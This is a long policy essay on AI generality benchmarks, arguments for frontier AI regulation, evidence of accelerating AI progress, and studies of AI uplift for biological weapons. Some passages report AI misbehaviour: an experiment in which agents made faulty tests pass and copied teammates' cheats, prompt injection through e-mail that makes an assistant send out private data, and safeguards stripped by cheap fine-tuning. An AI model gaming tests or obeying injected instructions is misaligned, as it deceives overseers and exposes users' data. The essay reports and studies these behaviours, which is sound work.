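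ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to what Chollet had in mind. It is a collection of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and must work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number needed by people playing the same game for the first time. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games.

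In the spring the leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their attempts and finds that the models often understood the effect of a single action but misunderstood the game as a whole. By September, OpenAI's Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the first setup, the model could carry forward from move to move only the notes it had chosen to write. In the second, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed the history of long games. With this help, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

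The results of 4 December show the same gap. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its maker's software and 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent. OpenAI had already complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's model at the time had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but on the official leaderboard neither it nor any rival got past the first level of one of the games. The OpenAI model finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

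The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, but the higher score is a better guide to what the models can do for a customer, who normally gets the memory features along with the model. A person who forgot their reasons after every move would also play badly. But the gap makes it harder to write rules about models, because outsiders can add such software too. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 99 per cent on the public games from two older Claude models without changing the models. They had the models write down each game's rules as a program and check it against what happened next.

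Learning of this kind also doesn't need a giant company's computers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open-weight model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It ran on one graphics processor for nine hours with no internet connection, and it was not trained on the test games. The system tries a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has rejected. Everything it learns about a game is in those notes and the model's working text, and the trained parameters don't change. An animal's brain changes when it learns, but by Chollet's measure that difference doesn't matter if the behaviour improves as fast.

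Longer practice gives a similar result. The research group Epoch AI had models play the same board game ten times. Ou finds in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially from one game to the next.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of ordinary life, and Astra is efficient in the number of actions it takes, not in money. Its best run cost about $19,000, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted. The foundation plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, which will examine whether a system can invent ideas as well as apply them. Still, the claim that AI can only repeat what its makers trained it on has become very hard to defend.

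### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. In one, the model sees a picture of several mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, under which a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

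Some drop is expected when a model must answer a question correctly sixteen times in a row. Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try, so if its errors fell at random, it would give sixteen right answers in a row about 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better than that because it gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Such errors are less worrying because a tester who finds one can find it again. But across all 18 models, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and a short test can easily miss those errors.

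Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that put the models at a disadvantage. They kept a question only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed it, and they dropped the whole family if fewer than three of four people could answer the original. Even so, the people got only 91 per cent of the remaining originals right, and nobody asked them sixteen times. If a person's errors fell at random at that rate, they would answer a whole family correctly about one time in five. So the exam shows where models are weak, but not that people are more reliable.

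About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path, or by miscounting objects. Many errors of this kind are to be expected, since 58 per cent of the questions include pictures, but reasoning also helps less with visual questions than with mathematical ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical questions and by only 3 on visual ones, evidently because more reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the picture.

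People showed roughly the opposite pattern. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found models weak at visual tasks that people can do. On its 2,876 visual questions, all checked to be solvable by people, the best of eight models reached 65.6 per cent, even with three tries at each question. These results are the best remaining support for Brooks's premise from tasks done on a computer. Animals could see well long before humans could do algebra, and AI has developed these abilities in nearly the reverse order.

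### Hands and roads

His premise has more support for physical tasks, though the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier and robots may have improved since. In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that companies would not give humanoid robots human dexterity by training them on videos of people at work, because videos don't record what hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up a match and light it. Engineers could train language models on the Internet, but they had no comparable record of touch. If he is right, a model's success with text is weak evidence of how soon robots will be able to fold laundry or nurse a patient.

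Driverless taxis are the most capable robots many people will have seen, and human staff still help them remotely. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said its cars got remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex city driving. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but in ambiguous scenes they can send a question to a human, who advises the car without taking over the steering.

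That arrangement showed its limits on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind and cars stood still in the road. One such request would have caused no trouble, but hundreds of junctions went dark together and every car in the fleet ran the same software. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, so they are less likely to all stop for the same reason.

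### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that people are general. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, rejected it in a December 2025 podcast interview, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that evolution specialised human beings for getting around the physical world and dealing with one another, and that they are poor at much else, including chess. In his view, people seem general to themselves only because they can't conceive of the problems that would show otherwise.

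Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, because its time, memory and data are limited. But he argued that a brain with enough of all three can in principle learn anything that a computer can compute. He thought it remarkable that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented chess at all, let alone built airliners.

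LeCun replied that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 ways of sorting them into two classes, such as "cat" and "not cat". A brain has about 10^14 connections. If each stores about 32 bits, the brain can be in at most 2 raised to the power 3.2 × 10^15 states, so it can represent at most that many ways of sorting the patterns, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

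The calculation is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because nearly all of those ways of sorting are patternless lists that no creature would have a reason to learn, and Hassabis had already granted that no mind is universal. His own argument has a similar weakness, since what a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is little evidence of what people can actually do.

LeCun's view weakens Brooks's premise more than it does any claim about AI. If human intelligence is also specialised, covering only part of it does not make AI the narrower of the two. The results of Kelly and colleagues fit this reading fairly well, since different questions are hard for people and for models. On Hassabis's view, people meet a real standard of generality, and a model that misreads simple pictures still falls short of it. Neither view establishes how much harm a system can do.

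### Which sense matters to a regulator

How much generality matters to a regulator depends on what it is responsible for. An authority that licenses driverless taxis needs to know whether they drive competently and reliably, not whether their software could learn an unrelated task such as chess. A hospital regulator should worry about a model that reads the same scan differently on different days. Both can write use-based rules without deciding whether AI is general.

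Breadth also leaves no single regulator responsible for the whole model. The model that solves physics problems and reads Napoleonic ciphers also meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. An agency for medicines or banks would see only the uses within its field. That strengthens the case for having one body test the model itself before it reaches any product.

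Breadth is a reason to examine a general-purpose model centrally only if at least one of its abilities is dangerous. A model that was mediocre in a hundred fields would give each field's regulator a little more to do, and would hardly need a law of its own. Personal computers are used in every field too, and nobody licenses them. The comparison is imperfect, because a computer does nothing for a chemist or a burglar until someone with the skill to write the program does so, while a general-purpose model already has much of that skill.

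An AI system can have a dangerous ability without being as general as an animal. A model that can't act physically can still advise a person who can. Unreliability is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because accidents and misuse depend on different measures of performance. A hospital needs the right answer every time, so the relevant measure is something like the strict one in *Humanity's First Exam*. Someone using a model to break into a computer network can often try again after a failure, and may need only one success.

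## The case for tailored rules from growth and scale

If central oversight of a general-purpose model depends on the model having a dangerous ability, somebody has to find out whether it does. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should place duties on developers before anyone knows whether a model has such an ability. Most of the paper's 24 authors worked at universities and policy institutes, but several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the rules would cover. Jonas Schuett, the critic of legal definitions of AI, was also an author.

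They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They didn't think the models of 2023 had such abilities, but thought it prudent to assume the next generation might.

This case for tailored rules does not cover narrow systems, even dangerous ones. A program that searches for the most poisonous molecules could do great harm, but its makers know what it does. That makes them easier to hold liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know what the model does.

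### Three problems and the rules that follow from them

Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers add computing power and data, a language model's average error in predicting the next word or part of a word falls smoothly, but particular skills can arrive suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues mention modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that models solve more problems when told to think step by step, and companies connect models to search engines and other tools.

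Nobody can test a model on every task it might do, so the proposal calls for safety standards listing the dangerous abilities a developer must test for before release. Outside experts would check the results, and the developer would repeat the tests when somebody found a way to draw more capability from the model. Rules for hospitals or banks would not address this risk, because the people most likely to exploit an undiscovered ability are criminals, whom no industry regulator supervises.

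Released models are also hard to keep safe. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an e-mail that make the recipient's AI assistant send out private data. Harm also often depends on facts the developer can't see, since the same paragraph may be advertising for one customer and propaganda for another. Safety tests done at release therefore go out of date. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulators need ongoing information, through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections. They also suggest a supervisory authority that can fine companies.

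Finally, AI capabilities spread beyond the companies that develop them. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to make but far less to run, which meant that many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Even when a company keeps its parameters secret, others commonly match its results within a year or two.

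A fine comes too late once thousands of people have copied a model, which is the main reason to consider requiring a licence before release, as for new medicines. A thief could also take the model before release, so the proposal's options include licensing development as well, on condition that developers protect the model against theft. American law has precedents for this. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who keep certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

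Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences at length but were cautious about them. They wanted licences only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and they thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. Ignorance about what a model can do is a good reason to require tests and reports but a weaker reason to forbid release, because a regulator that does not know what to look for cannot make sensible decisions about licences.

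### Risks that belong to no single application

Arbel, Tokson and Lin reach a similar conclusion through legal analysis in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They use "systemic" to mean regulating the technology itself, starting with research and development, as well as its particular uses. They argue that AI differs from earlier technologies because models acquire abilities that nobody programmed, their internal workings are opaque even to their makers, people can copy them cheaply, and they increasingly act on their own. The alignment problem underlies these differences. It is the unsolved task of getting an AI system to pursue its goals while respecting human values.

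Arbel and colleagues begin with an experiment on a Meta model that had cost about $5 million to train. The model refused to help recreate the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers then removed its safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the altered model answered. Arbel and colleagues add that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. They are interested in how easily an outsider undid the developer's precautions. A rule for hospitals, banks or laboratories would not have applied to anyone involved until somebody tried to make the virus.

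Their list of risks runs from discrimination and fraud through unemployment to human extinction, and its great length weakens the argument a little. Credit law already covers discrimination in lending, whatever tool the lender uses. The case for systemic rules is stronger where one fault enters many products at once, or where harm can occur before there is any product. For example, AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones. No industry regulator supervises that use, and a rule that applies only once a company sells something would not cover it.

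### How fast abilities have grown

Both arguments depend on the assumption that AI's abilities grow faster than legislators can follow. One piece of evidence comes from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That rise took fourteen months, while the European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from a first draft into force.

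A saturated test can't show further progress, and this one only covers problems whose answers can be marked right or wrong. AI performs less impressively where someone has to judge the work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives an example on its *Notes* page. Recent AI agents wrote software changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of them.

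The first problem in the 2023 proposal depends on growth being unexpected, not just fast. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts had expected a large gain by December, but most of it arrived about seven months early.

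Evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

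The cause matters because help from AI could compound, with each model speeding up work on the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much help would double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, so if AI improves only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power, finding methods two to three times as fast with the same computers takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times the labour, since the easy ideas run out, and says the figure is very uncertain.

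*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning models that OpenAI got a year earlier. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Each company sped up once: OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

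OpenAI has been more open about *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

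That does not mean AI is improving seven times faster, because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable in those years, so the older trend made progress look slower than it was.

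The recent drop may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

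None of these doubts supports the view that legislators have plenty of time. Even if progress has not accelerated, models went from failing nearly every Tier 4 problem to solving nearly every one in little more than a year. Whether the pace has doubled matters more for forecasts of the next few years, where the evidence is weakest.

### One fault, a billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. At this scale, even very rare faults matter. If a model gave dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations, and each user had one conversation a week, it would give dangerous advice 1,200 times a week. A tester who ran 10,000 conversations before release would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault.

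Scale alone doesn't distinguish AI from other software, though. Phone operating systems run nearly identical code on billions of devices, and nobody needs a licence to publish one. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also correct a fault for every user at once, which is much faster than correcting the same mistake among a million doctors, though it can't do this for copies of an open-weight model. The number of users is therefore mainly a reason to require incident reporting, so that faults are found quickly and reported to the developer, who is often the only one able to fix them.

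AI agents also read and build on one another's work, so a fault in one may spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a mistake in one of the tests that checked its code, so correct code always failed. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. He counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

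Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

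Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

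But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, so a teammate's cheat also showed them how to pass, which may explain some of the copying.

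Even so, someone who tested Luna alone would have found a small problem and missed a very large one. This supports a standard under which developers test models in groups, and the record of Claude Opus suggests that training can make a difference. But the customer who sets up a team of agents also affects whether they cheat. When one sentence in the instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The customer writes the instructions, so a duty on the developer would not cover them.

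### Capability, forecasts and the wrong target

All this evidence concerns ability rather than harm, and METR distinguishes between them. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, although METR thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Supporters of early rules can reply that a warning is useful only if it comes before the harm. That is a fair argument for testing and reporting, which cost a large developer little, but anyone who wants to stop a release needs evidence that the particular model makes some serious harm more likely.

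Another objection is that the most worrying systems are decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. These dates give some support to those who expect AI to change the economy slowly.

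The forecasts are less comforting for a legislator worried about accidents or attacks. A model could be the best hacker in the world and still fail this definition because it was mediocre at something unrelated, such as divorce law. On the same condition, the median expert also gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039, which is soon enough to plan for. The panel answered before the autumn's results, and its forecast for software tasks already looked slow. None of this shows that 2050 is wrong for the milestone the panel considered, but legislators need to address dangerous abilities before a system can do everything.

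A third objection is that early rules may target the wrong thing. Anderljung and colleagues suggested training compute as a first way to identify frontier models, with 10^26 operations as a possible threshold. They also warned that better data and methods could produce leading models with less compute. A law that relied on the threshold alone would miss those models. This risk may be growing, since a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

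Replacing compute with pretraining loss would create other problems. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's concerns, writes that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. The 2023 proposal calls for experts to update the standards regularly for this reason. Dickinson's account of outdated rules suggests that this would be difficult, and regulators would need staff who understood the technology as well as the companies do.

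### The timing dilemma

David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Large language models, which Brooks did not foresee in 2017, had more than a billion users by 2026, and nobody could recall the open-weight models already released.

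The dilemma is less severe for some rules than for others. Legislators can require companies to report test results and accidents without having to guess right about the technology, and the reports give them information they need to write later rules. Several American states have since passed versions of this requirement. If it proves pointless, a legislature can repeal it, and the companies will not object. Licensing is riskier because the agency has to know what makes a model safe, and because repeal is harder once licensed companies have a reason to defend a system that protects them from newcomers.

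Legislators can also decide in advance what evidence would trigger stricter duties. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a voluntary version, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The measure might need replacing, but it would still make sense to require this understanding and monitoring before companies go further.

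Somebody must then judge whether a company has met the condition, and at present outsiders depend on the company for the evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were by invitation. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. That motive is reasonable, but it is also a reason to let a public authority see the evidence in confidence.

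## Biological weapons and the test of what AI adds

One of the dangerous abilities Anderljung and colleagues had in mind in 2023 was helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested this ability by giving some people AI and others only a search engine. The comparison matters because a chatbot that explains a disease adds no danger if a library book explains it just as well.

*Marginal risk* is the chance of harm when people have AI and existing tools, minus the chance when they have existing tools alone. It is a precise way to ask whether AI is uniquely powerful. If Brooks was right that other tools would work just as well, the marginal risk is zero.

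### Subtracting the existing risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method for assessing open-weight models. An analyst should first name the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the risk that exists without such models and the defences already in place. The analyst should then assess how much risk the models add and how easily society could defend against it, and finally state the assumptions.

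Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. The biology study showed that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not that this information was hard to find elsewhere. By contrast, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because the models let people with no photo-editing skill make such images of anyone. They also acknowledged that their method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

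An example with invented numbers shows how the subtraction works. Suppose an attacker with only the internet has a 20 per cent chance of producing a workable plan, a 5 per cent chance of carrying out the laboratory work and a 2 per cent chance of obtaining the materials. The attacker needs all three. If they are independent, the chance of managing them all is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. If AI raises the chance of a workable plan to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the chance of managing all three becomes 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000. The marginal risk is therefore 6 in 10,000.

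In this example, AI makes success four times as likely, but success is still very unlikely. A legislator can learn little from the multiplier alone. Researchers can use trials to estimate how much better people do with AI, but they mostly have to guess the chance of a real attack without AI and the number of people who would try. AI could also increase that number if it made an attack look feasible.

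The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Under one American bill, only help that is "not otherwise publicly available" counts. If the models already on the market count as publicly available, each new model is compared only with the last one, and a long series of small increases might never add up to a risk the law covers.

### Plans on paper

The first careful comparisons appeared in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise run for RAND, an American research organisation, in which teams of experts played terrorists planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). The models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

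In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported on a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 made their answers at most slightly more accurate than the internet did, and the difference was too small to be conclusive.

Walsh (2024) warned against treating either result as settled. RAND's study had only 15 groups of three people, and in a study that small, differences between teams can easily hide a moderate effect of the model. Experts also have less to gain from a chatbot than beginners do. When Los Alamos National Laboratory began to work with OpenAI on the subject later in 2024, it pointed out that such experiments measured only written answers, and a good plan is only the first of the three steps in the invented example.

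By the spring of 2025, the results of planning exercises had changed. Anthropic asked novices to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, and biosecurity experts graded the plans. According to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries—And Triggers a New AI Safety Level* (2025), people who used Claude Opus 4 produced plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those of people who had only the internet. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the model had also done significantly better than earlier ones (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

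A plan that scores 2.53 times as high isn't 2.53 times as likely to work, and company trials of this period often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic called its response precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. The safeguards it then applied were meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect its parameters from theft, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some of the company's next models to reach its own high-risk level for biology, Fortune (2025) reported.

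Epoch AI examined the tests behind such decisions and found no strong evidence in them that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It attributed this more to flaws in the tests than to the limits of the models, because the tests left out physical obstacles and the companies disclosed too little about some tests for outsiders to know what they measured. It still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified. That position is defensible, but it bases the safeguards on uncertainty about the risk, and better evidence could show that they were unnecessary or too weak.

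A larger study without laboratory work followed in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, the novices with AI also scored higher than the experts, who had no AI.

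The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and just ten novices did the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet. The other 47 typically did one long computing task each. But the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices were evidently not getting the best out of them. The benefit could therefore grow as people become better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

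### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each was randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks that served as a harmless model of the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught the novices how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

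Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI made no detectable difference on this measure, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance.

However, so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

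Other measures tended to favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In one basic task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues designed another analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is far below the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found in on-screen tests with models of the same generation.

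The novices' opinions fit the smaller figure. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. In the cell-growing task, people who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

A later review of the records complicates this apparently good evidence that hands-on skill is the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had credited 56 people with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them, about one in five, succeeded, which suggested that the difficulty lay in the lab work. But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for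 wrong materials along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen both materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29, or 41 per cent, succeeded.

Part of the failure was therefore due to bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly worded questions much worse than the newer models do. Only a new trial could show whether a newer model would have raised everyone else's success rate to 41 per cent, since the 29 who chose correctly may have been more able or more careful than the rest.

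The trial also leaves out much of what a real attacker would face. The novices had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks as separate exercises rather than as one project. But they had only four hours a day for two months, could not ask anyone for help, and had no cause they cared about. Their average performance is of limited use for estimating the risk of an attack, because an attack needs only one unusually able or persistent person to succeed.

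### The newest models

Laboratory trials cannot keep up with models that appear every few weeks, so the newest evidence comes from tests that developers and outside evaluators run around the time of release. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the second if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

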